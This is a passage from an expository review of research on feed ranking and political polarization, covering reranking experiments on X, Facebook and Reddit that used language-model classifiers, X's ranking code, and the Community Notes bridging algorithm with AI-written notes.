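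This is a problem for the Friedkin-Johnsen model as planners use it, because turning a feed on and then off again restores the old weights, which should return people to their original opinions. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation that keeps the averaging but lets the ties change. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People newly exposed to it started following conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. On this account, a temporary change in ranking creates ties that remain after the algorithm is switched off.

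People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how they respond, so the comparison is not conclusive. The asymmetry remained after the sample was reweighted by age, education and similar characteristics, but this reweighting can't account for personality.

On X, the ranking rule shifted the average opinion, which is possible in theory when ties are one-way. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably. If so, the parties moved further apart on these issues while their feelings about each other stayed the same.

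### Short sessions of recommended videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface to control the recommendations. In four experiments, 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, they chose each new video from four suggestions. A balanced system suggested two from each side, and a slanted one suggested three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

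The slanted system changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. Attitudes barely changed. Only two of the many comparisons were statistically significant, both in the same experiment, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no detectable effect compared with sequences that stayed at a constant level.

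An average session lasted only 23 minutes, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing. They did detect one kind of persuasion. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people with moderate views a liberal or conservative first video, and those who got the conservative one ended up slightly more conservative than those who got the liberal one. The difference was detectable when recommendations were slanted toward more videos from the same side, but not when they were balanced. This is the clearest sign of attraction in any of these experiments, and it came from people whose views were already not far from either side.

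### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Nyhan and colleagues measured both feelings and positions on Facebook, and neither changed. The gap between the model and the Facebook result therefore can't be due to the model predicting positions and the experiment measuring only feelings. Neither is always easier to change. Levy's intervention affected feelings but not positions, and the X algorithm did the reverse.

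Short duration is a weak explanation for not finding effects that would appear within months. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that reranking posts by their content, regardless of who wrote them, changed feelings toward the other party by two points in ten days. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several content-based changes for up to six months and found that they narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 points. The interventions differed, so the two figures can't show how an effect changes over time, but they show that a feed can change feelings within days and that the longer study did not find a larger effect. Effects could still build up over decades of use. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects by age or by years on Facebook, which is some evidence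 against such a build-up, but they could not observe how the platform had affected people before 2020.

The role of stable adult opinions is harder to assess because the model already includes stability, as the weight a person gives their innate opinion. A stubborn person who reads only Facebook and an impressionable person who gets most of their politics from family and television would both give the feed little weight when updating their opinions, so the Facebook experiment would look the same in both cases. The X results suggest that stability depends on the question, since views on events then in the news changed within seven weeks but party attachment didn't.

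No experiment has tested a network-wide change. Averaging alone would add little to the Facebook effect, but a network-wide change could also alter what people write. Stray and colleagues expect this to reduce polarization further, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators adapt to what ranks well. They acknowledge that their design, which treats one user at a time, cannot estimate these network-wide effects.

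Which ties an experiment weakens may matter more than any of these factors. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports experiments on X in which paying people to unfollow such influencers improved their feelings toward the other party by 23.5% relative to a control group, an effect that lasted at least six months. Facebook's demotion also reached like-minded accounts that rarely mentioned politics. A cousin and a professional provocateur get the same edge weight if they appear equally often, but the evidence suggests that users respond to them differently.

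The results for Republicans in the Twitter experiment contradict the attraction assumption, the results for moderates in the video experiments support it, and most of the other results are too close to zero to decide. People may move toward views near their own and ignore or resist distant ones, which would fit both sets of results. Testing this would require systematically varying the distance between the reader's views and the source's, which none of these experiments did. For example, the accounts Bail and colleagues used drew messages at random from across the opposing side.

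### The planner's choice when distance matters

The planner's best choice depends heavily on which of these assumptions holds. Suppose a user's opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner can show them more of one of three accounts, with opinions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Under pure attraction, the pull is proportional to the gap, so the planner should pick the account at 0.9. If the user instead ignores opinions more than 0.5 away from their own, that account has no effect, and the planner should pick the one at 0.6. In a whole network of such users, the planner would first connect moderates on the two sides, then connect people who started further apart only once their opinions were close enough to influence each other.

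If distant views repel people instead, the account at 0.9 does harm and the planner should show less of it. A tie that repels acts like a negative weight. Two people with innate opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of weight 0.2 settle at about 0.71 and −0.71. With a weight of −0.2, the equations give 1.67 and −1.67, which are beyond the ends of the scale, and with a weight of −0.5 there is no resting point. The disagreement-seeking rule joins the people who are furthest apart, so it would pick the wrong ties. Cutting those ties, as Chitra and Musco's administrator does, would reduce polarization.

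*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* attributes part of the platform's political sorting to users blocking accounts from the other party. If a planner moves a politically distant account up someone's feed, that person may block it, which would remove the tie altogether.

A planner who doesn't know which assumption holds could choose the account at 0.6. If the attraction assumption holds, that account would exert about 43% less pull than the account at 0.9. The limit is hard to locate because it may vary by person and by issue.

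## Experiments in which language models reranked posts

When a planner lowers the edge weight between a user and a cousin, the user sees less of everything the cousin posts, birthday photos as well as attacks on the other party. Two field experiments in 2024 instead reranked posts mostly by their content rather than their author. They used language models because no team of people could rate thousands of users' posts in the seconds it takes a page to load.

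Judging posts also indirectly changes the strength of ties between people, without the planner having to decide how much influence each person should have. Suppose a ranking rule hides 91% of hostile posts, as one of these experiments did. Someone who writes one hostile post in twenty would lose about 5% of their exposure, and someone who writes eight in ten would lose 73%.

### Reranking a live feed from outside

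Unlike the Facebook experiments run with Meta, the two newer ones used a browser extension, a small program that participants installed and that could alter a page before they saw it. On X, it worked as follows:

1. The user opens the feed, and X sends the browser a batch of posts.
2. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards the text to the researchers' server.
3. The server scores the posts, changes their order and sends them back.
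4. The browser displays the result as if it had come from X.

This took about three seconds in the first experiment and one to two in the second. The control group's posts were also sent out and returned, but in their original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

Researchers can use this method without a platform's cooperation, but it doesn't work in phone apps. The extension also has access only to posts the platform has already picked. To show people other posts, researchers have to collect a stock of them themselves.

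### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make people colder toward the other party in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose "For You" feeds on X contained at least 5% political posts. Their feeds stayed the same for three days, and then a browser extension changed the feeds of about half of them for seven days. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in an experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in a parallel one that added them.

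A small classifier first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, asking whether it expressed:

- partisan animosity, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices that help one's own party
- support for violence against the other side
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
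- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of facts, meaning skepticism toward those that favor the other party's worldview

A post with at least four yeses counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", or as hostile for short. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

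The reranking had less to do with democracy than its label suggests. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation tended to occur together, so an angry partisan post could reach the threshold of four categories without mentioning democratic rules. Support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and violence formed a separate cluster of only three, so a calmly worded post that expressed all three but fit no other category would not have been moved.

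In the first experiment, the server moved each hostile post down by ten times its position times its score. A post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant looked at in a day. In the second experiment, the server inserted hostile posts. It drew them at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recently recommended to other participants from the same party.

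| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

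Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The effects measured after the experiment only just differ from zero. But the ratings of two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, both after the experiment and while people were scrolling. Participants probably weren't answering to please the researchers, because about three quarters said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X.

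The two effects are about the same size, although one treatment changed exposure much more than the other. Cutting exposure by 91% warmed people by 2.1 points, so if warmth changed in proportion to exposure, raising it by 23% should have cooled them by about half a point. The added posts may have had more effect because they scored so high and came from the feeds of people on the participant's own side. The larger effect could also be due to chance, since half a point is within the confidence interval.

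The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants about the other seven attitudes on the list, and none of the changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer toward the other party, but the study did not find that they became more committed to democratic rules or more willing to cooperate.

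Reposts, likes and daily visits didn't change significantly either. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but this is less certain for time spent on X. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on the platform, compared with 47 in their control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a platform would care about a 10% loss, and it would take a larger experiment to find out whether the difference is real.

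### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and colleagues, began as a competition. Research teams submitted 21 algorithms, and judges picked eight finalists. Three of these went into the experiment, and the organizers added two of their own. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the five algorithms, called rankers, or to a control group that saw the ordinary feed. Each ranker had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 users, and the control group was about twice as large.

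Both of the organizers' rankers only reorder posts and comments. They use Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped to fund this part of the study. *Uprank Bridging* averages six scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and moves high-scoring items up. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts two groups of negative scores:

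score = bridging − ½ × manipulative rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Manipulative rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and toxicity includes insults and threats. If two posts both score 0.6 for bridging, the first ranker would rank them equally. The second ranker would place them far apart if one scored 0.2 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.1 for toxicity, for a total of 0.45, and the other scored 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 0.05. Each ranker moved the average item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

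Bridging usually means favoring content that people on opposing sides both rate well. These two rankers measure tone instead, without ratings from either side. *Diverse Approval* is closer to the usual meaning. It replaces posts about politics and social issues with other posts that GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, predicts both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needs a predicted rating of at least 3 out of 5 from each.

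*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of a user's feed with surprising posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California or a prominent conservative's praise for a Democrat. GPT-4o rates candidate posts in advance and filters out those that are outrage bait, conspiratorial or strongly partisan. The ranker also picks posts in which a source the user tends to agree with expresses an unwelcome opinion, or a source the user tends to oppose expresses an agreeable one.

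*Add News* inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable, and these posts can make up to 15% of the feed. A quarter of the initial selection comes from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. A language model matches the stories to topics the user has seen before, but no model evaluates their tone. The ranker therefore still selects posts mainly by source, much like Levy's experiment, which invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets.

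### A small fall in polarization

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | X | Facebook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |
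| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* | −0.20* |

The first two columns are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes of use per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

All five rankers have negative estimates for polarization, but only two are statistically significant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that the study lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart, so the results don't show that those two work and the others don't.

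The pooled fall of 0.027 standard deviations is in an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1), which is less than 4% of the average gap of about 40. The thermometer result is easier to understand, but only the index result is statistically significant at the usual level.

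The 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Stray and colleagues compare this change with the 2.1 points in the X experiment, in which Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party. About half of the narrowing in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. If the thermometer ratings divide the same way, warmth toward the other party rose by about 0.7 points, a third of the effect in the X experiment.

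### Ten outcomes, and time counted three ways

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024), the plan that the team registered before the experiment began, lists ten primary outcomes. With ten tests, one false positive at the 5% level would not be surprising. A strict correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The worse reported experience, with a p-value of about 0.2%, would still be significant under this correction, but the result for polarization, at about 2 to 3%, would not.

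The strict correction may be too conservative for the polarization results, since four of the five rankers aimed to reduce polarization and all five estimates are in the same direction. But the evidence that the rankers worsened people's experience is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. The experience questions covered, for example, whether people had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline in reported experience came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both insert posts from accounts the user may not follow. Add News had the largest estimated effects on both polarization and reported experience.

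There were no significant changes in well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Answers to questions placed in the feed, including one about negative emotions, also did not change significantly, but too few people answered them to detect a modest effect. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

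The tenth outcome was time on the platforms. The primary measure in the registered plan was total time across the three platforms, which fell by 0.19 minutes a day, a change that is not significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues emphasize that use of X increased, which suggests that a platform could reduce polarization without reducing the time people spend on it, but the plan includes comparisons between platforms only as a further analysis.

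The published time figures for all five rankers also match those for the two Perspective rankers alone almost exactly, even though Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The statistical model probably explains the match. It compares people on the same date who joined on the same day and have had the same number of days since their treatment began. The control group has an assigned start date in September, when the Perspective rankers began. The other three rankers began in October, so their users have almost nobody to be compared with and hardly affect the result. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives +0.13 minutes on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit. The rise on X is then less than half the published figure, and the effect depends on which ranker a platform picks.

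### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, completed the first survey and entered the analysis. Losing the rest affects whom the results apply to, but it can't have biased the comparison between groups, because nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks. The sample was 62% Democrats, and everyone in it used Chrome on a computer and was willing to let researchers record what they saw.

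Later losses are more worrying because they happened during treatment. Only 5,700 people answered the survey just before the November election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January. The team had allowed for up to 12,000 at the end. Dropout rates were nearly the same in the treatment and control groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

The treatment reached very little of most participants' social media use. The extension recorded about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across all three platforms, while half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For that half, the rankers may have changed less than a tenth of what they saw. Stray and colleagues reasonably argue that including phones would increase the effect, though nobody knows by how much. Participants in the X experiment were told to visit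 the site every day on a computer, and they spent 44 minutes a day there. This may help explain why that experiment produced a larger change in warmth toward the other party in only ten days.

The fall in polarization does not depend on heavy users of X. Among people who had not used X at all before the treatment, the fall was smaller, at 0.015 standard deviations, and not significant. It returned to 0.027 when the sample also included people who had used X for up to five minutes a week.

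### A small lasting effect or a large temporary one

Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have larger effects at first. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Most of the treatments were one-off, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, and the effects faded within two weeks. In *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), Keskintürk calls the paper a long-overdue correction and quotes its conclusion that such interventions are "not, on their own, a scalable solution".

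Stray and colleagues reply that a ranking change can reach every user at once and run indefinitely. Rough arithmetic supports them. If a one-off intervention has an effect of 5.4 points that fades steadily to zero over two weeks, the effect averages about 0.1 points over a year. A constant effect of 1.5 points is about fifteen times as large. To match it, everyone would have to repeat the intervention every 25 days, and it would have to work equally well each time.

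This reply assumes that the effect of a ranking change lasts as long as the change does. The experiment is weaker evidence for that than the description "six-month trial" suggests. By the last survey, the Perspective rankers had been running for about four months and the other three rankers for about three months, or slightly less on Facebook. The published estimate also combines the last survey with the one before the election, which supplied 60% of the follow-up responses. At the time of the pre-election survey, those other three rankers had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for only one to two weeks on Facebook.

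Stray and colleagues believe they measured the effect after users had adjusted, citing industry experience that adjustment takes about three months. Separate estimates for the two surveys would test this. The project's summary calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the results don't show that the effect grew over time, and neither experiment followed people after their feeds returned to normal.

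Researchers also disagree about where to direct effort. Olson (2025) reports in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* that Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool but hard to scale, and want changes to political elites' behavior and to the incentives that fuel conflict. Stray and colleagues answer that a platform's ranking rule is one of those incentives, although an extension on a few thousand computers gives no politician a reason to write differently.

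### When the scoring model is wrong

Piccardi and colleagues stored each post's score and reused it for other participants, as any large platform would to save money. A mistake in scoring a post can therefore affect every feed in which the post appears, while a mistake in changing a tie between two people affects only that pair.

Some of the errors were mechanical. If GPT-3.5 took more than eight seconds to answer, the server recorded a "no". A hostile post that should have received exactly four yeses could be missed because of one slow response. The server also analyzed only text, so it missed hostility in images and videos. Errors like these weaken a treatment and probably reduce its measured effect.

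Defining the categories is a harder problem. The instructions given to GPT-3.5 for the category "biased evaluation of facts" included posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political opinion. In earlier work, a language model had labeled the eight categories about as consistently as trained annotators agreed with one another. GPT-3.5 was a fast and cheap choice even in 2024, and current models would make fewer careless errors, but someone would still have to decide what counts as hostile.

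The Perspective rankers depend on classifiers scoring posts correctly. The published accuracy of the classifier for affinity, one of the six bridging scores, implies that it scores the wrong comment higher in about one in seven pairs where only one comment shows affinity. For insults and identity attacks, the rate is about one in 33. These figures come from comments on forums and news sites, not from posts on X or Facebook. The team also dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly gave higher scores to longer text.

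Diverse Approval's ratings were not systematically checked. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges what Republicans or Democrats value, the ranker's weak result is poor evidence about whether content that both sides like reduces polarization.

Classification errors matter most politically if they affect one party more than the other. In the X experiment, GPT-3.5 classified 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have seen more hostile posts, but the model's instructions could also have contributed to the difference. They listed challenges to the legitimacy of election results as an undemocratic practice, and the best-known examples in 2024 were Republican claims about the 2020 election. Overall agreement with human annotators can't separate these explanations, because a model can agree with people on most posts and still make more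 errors about one party. Researchers could test for uneven treatment by swapping the party names in a post and checking whether its score changes.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in how the treatment affected people's feelings. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, polarization also fell by similar amounts, 0.032 standard deviations for Republicans and 0.026 for Democrats, but other outcomes differed by party. Republicans' news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations while Democrats' rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05, so the study found no overall change despite the decline among Republicans. Reported experience worsened mainly among Democrats. These are two of many subgroup comparisons, but the gap in news knowledge is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A platform that adopted one of these rankers would need to check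 each party's results separately, because a ranker can reduce hostility equally in both parties and still leave one less informed.

### How X uses language models now

X already ranks its main feed with a model derived from a language model. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code X released in January 2026 uses an architecture adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. X's description of its system, *x algorithm*, says the model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and that a post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions. It also says X removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

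The two experiments used language models to answer questions about a post's text, while X's ranking model uses a person's past engagement to predict what they will do next. A model can have the architecture of a language model without classifying posts as hostile or not.

X also still adjusts the strength of ties. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that the platform had begun to favor replies from accounts a user follows. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X published code in August that also covers its filters for problematic content.

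The closest parallel to the experiments is a more recent check at X, in which Grok labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick describes it in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outsider's reading of code that X released after November 24, 2026. X now looks up Grok's labels for the top 200 candidate posts while building a feed. If a post is labeled as fishing for replies, its predicted replies are supposed to add nothing to its ranking score.

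The weights that Mick lists show how much this could matter. A predicted like counts for 0.708 points, a reply between two people who follow each other for 20, and a tap on "not interested" for −55.72. If the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of such a reply and a 0.5% chance of "not interested", its score from these three actions is 0.07 + 0.20 − 0.28, or about −0.01. With the label, the reply no longer counts and the score falls to −0.21. Mick could not confirm that this last step is active, because the switch for it is not in the public code.

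On this reading, X has built most of what a planner would need to rank by content, but it uses the labels against spam and engagement bait, not hostility between parties. The code also includes a rule, currently switched off, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than seven reposts per hundred likes or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", although the rule is based on reactions to the post, not its content.

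Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and other apps on the same network. People will be able to choose or design their own feeds and use them on any device the apps support. But people who choose a feed meant to reduce hostility may already be less hostile than others, so researchers will need to assign feeds at random to measure the feeds' effects.

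## Ranking by agreement across camps, and training AI on the same signal

The Diverse Approval ranker, which had no clear effect on polarization, used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would value. X asks people directly, though for a narrower purpose. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X was the first platform to use bridging-based ranking in this way at scale, and in 2025 Meta adopted the algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

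### How the algorithm scores a note

The program started in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large group of like-minded raters could push through a note that only they liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced this rule in early 2022. It now counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and it predicts each rating from four terms:

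predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean is the same for every rating. Leniency is higher for raters who call most notes helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Note quality is the remaining support that the other terms don't account for, and only this term counts in a note's favor.

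The algorithm gets no data on which party anyone supports. It sets all the numbers together so that the predictions fit the actual ratings, and people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. In practice, negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

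Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and two camps have viewpoints of 1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp and ten from the second rate two notes.

| | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Helpful overall | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note 2 | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

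The first camp's average rating should equal 0.2 + quality + note viewpoint, and the second camp's should equal 0.2 + quality − note viewpoint. For note 1 these averages are 1 and 0, which gives a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. For note 2 both averages are 0.8, so its quality is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that, to approve a note, X's main model currently requires a quality of at least 0.40, a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further checks. Note 2 therefore passes and note 1 fails, the opposite of the result under the old 84% rule. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

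The algorithm also penalizes large values, and it penalizes quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. When partisanship could explain a note's support, the model therefore mostly attributes it to partisanship. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on quality works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. In the example, the penalties reduce the two quality scores to about 0.26 and 0.48, which doesn't change the outcome. If the raters' viewpoints stayed the same, a thousand more "helpful" ratings from the first camp would leave note 1's quality score at 0.26.

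The rule is looser than the phrase "agreement across camps" suggests, because it requires high average approval across the two camps, which is easier to achieve than a majority in each. Suppose 50 people from each camp rate a third note, and everyone in the first camp finds it helpful but only 30% of the second does. Its quality is 0.45 before the penalty and 0.41 after it, and its viewpoint is about 0.34. X would show this note unless one of the further checks stopped it, although most of the second camp rejected it.

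### What the planner still decides

The planners who reweight ties aim for a particular pattern of opinions, usually one with less spread. Community Notes has no such target and leaves every tie unchanged. It adds a note under a post, visible to anyone who sees the post.

X still decides whose ratings count. In the original design, people had to have rated at least ten notes, and at least 66% of their early ratings had to match the label the note later received. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but also people who consistently disagree with the result.

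Wojcik and colleagues also chose the threshold to avoid showing poor notes, accepting that many good ones would go unseen. They used a single scale for viewpoints because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. If people divide over an issue along some other line, the model can't attribute one side's support to viewpoint and may count some of it as quality.

### Effects on readers, posts and raters

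Notes change what people believe and share. In a survey of Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a misleading post with its note were 26% less likely to agree with the post's main point than people who saw it alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a later experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

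*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,074 posts in spring 2023 and compared the 6,753 that received a note with weighted averages of posts that had spread in the same way but received none. Notes reduced later reposts by 45.7% and later views by 14.0%, so they changed exposure without changing ties between people. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.4%, which implies that about three quarters of them would have happened before the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) used 237,180 chains of reposts and estimated a larger drop of 61.2% in spread after a note appears.

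In an experiment with 1,810 participants, people on both sides of American politics also trusted notes more than plain warning labels (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024, *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*). Most of the difference came from the explanations in the notes, and little came from people trusting volunteers more than experts.

These results concern belief, sharing and trust. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) comes closer to measuring polarization, but among the people who rate notes, not readers. It compares the eight months before the 2022 change with the seven months after it. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less split into two clusters, and a score for how cleanly contributors divided into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions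 rose from 32% to 39%.

The split also weakened among people who took part in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the change. But the study had no control group, and a change in ratings may not reflect a change in opinions. New contributors could write notes only after their ratings had matched the eventual outcomes, which gave them a reason to guess what others would accept.

### Few notes, late notes and coordinated ratings

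X shows only 9% of proposed notes, and Meta shows 6%. Notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while Bertani and colleagues estimate the half-life of reposts there at about six hours, so most notes arrive after much of the audience has already seen the post.

Some of this shortage comes from too few ratings rather than from disagreement. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed every main check except the quality threshold. About a third of them had good enough ratings on average but needed more ratings. Many will never get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings that counted after their first day.

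Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already shown. The measures cover support, opposition and the number of raters in each camp. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the proposal added 35,945 notes to those X had published. When both rules approved a note, the proposal did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. X sometimes asks people to rate randomly chosen notes. Of these ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published, so the extra coverage somewhat lowers quality.

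Coordinated groups can also vote notes down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had earned helpful status after about three hours and lost it after about a day. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. According to Laprevotte's summary of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted in the paper's simulations.

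A rule that requires support from both camps makes notes easier to block than to promote. In Laprevotte's tests of the existing system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. The proposed rule would reduce suppression to 5.6% but raise promotion to 17.7%. A platform has to decide whether it is worse to let accounts suppress notes or promote them this way, and X's current rule errs toward suppression.

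Requiring agreement may also steer notes toward easy subjects. Bertani and colleagues cite research suggesting that notes on more polarizing posts are less likely to win broad approval, which would leave the most divisive posts without a correction. There is less evidence that notes acceptable to both sides must be bland. In a December 2021 survey covering only 38 notes, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement with misleading posts by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule.

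### Notes written by AI and rated by people

Another way to get more notes sooner is to let AI write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both write notes while only people rate them. The models would be trained on these ratings to write notes that both camps accept. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025.

Li and Bakker ran one of them for three months from November 2025. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters liked the AI notes better overall, but the difference came mostly from centrist and left-leaning raters, who scored them about 0.10 higher than the human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, and another of Li and Bakker's models implies that people far enough to the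 right preferred the human notes.

X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

The largest AI writer is now the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team operates. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it works:

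1. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a note that raters approve, and the system drops the rest.
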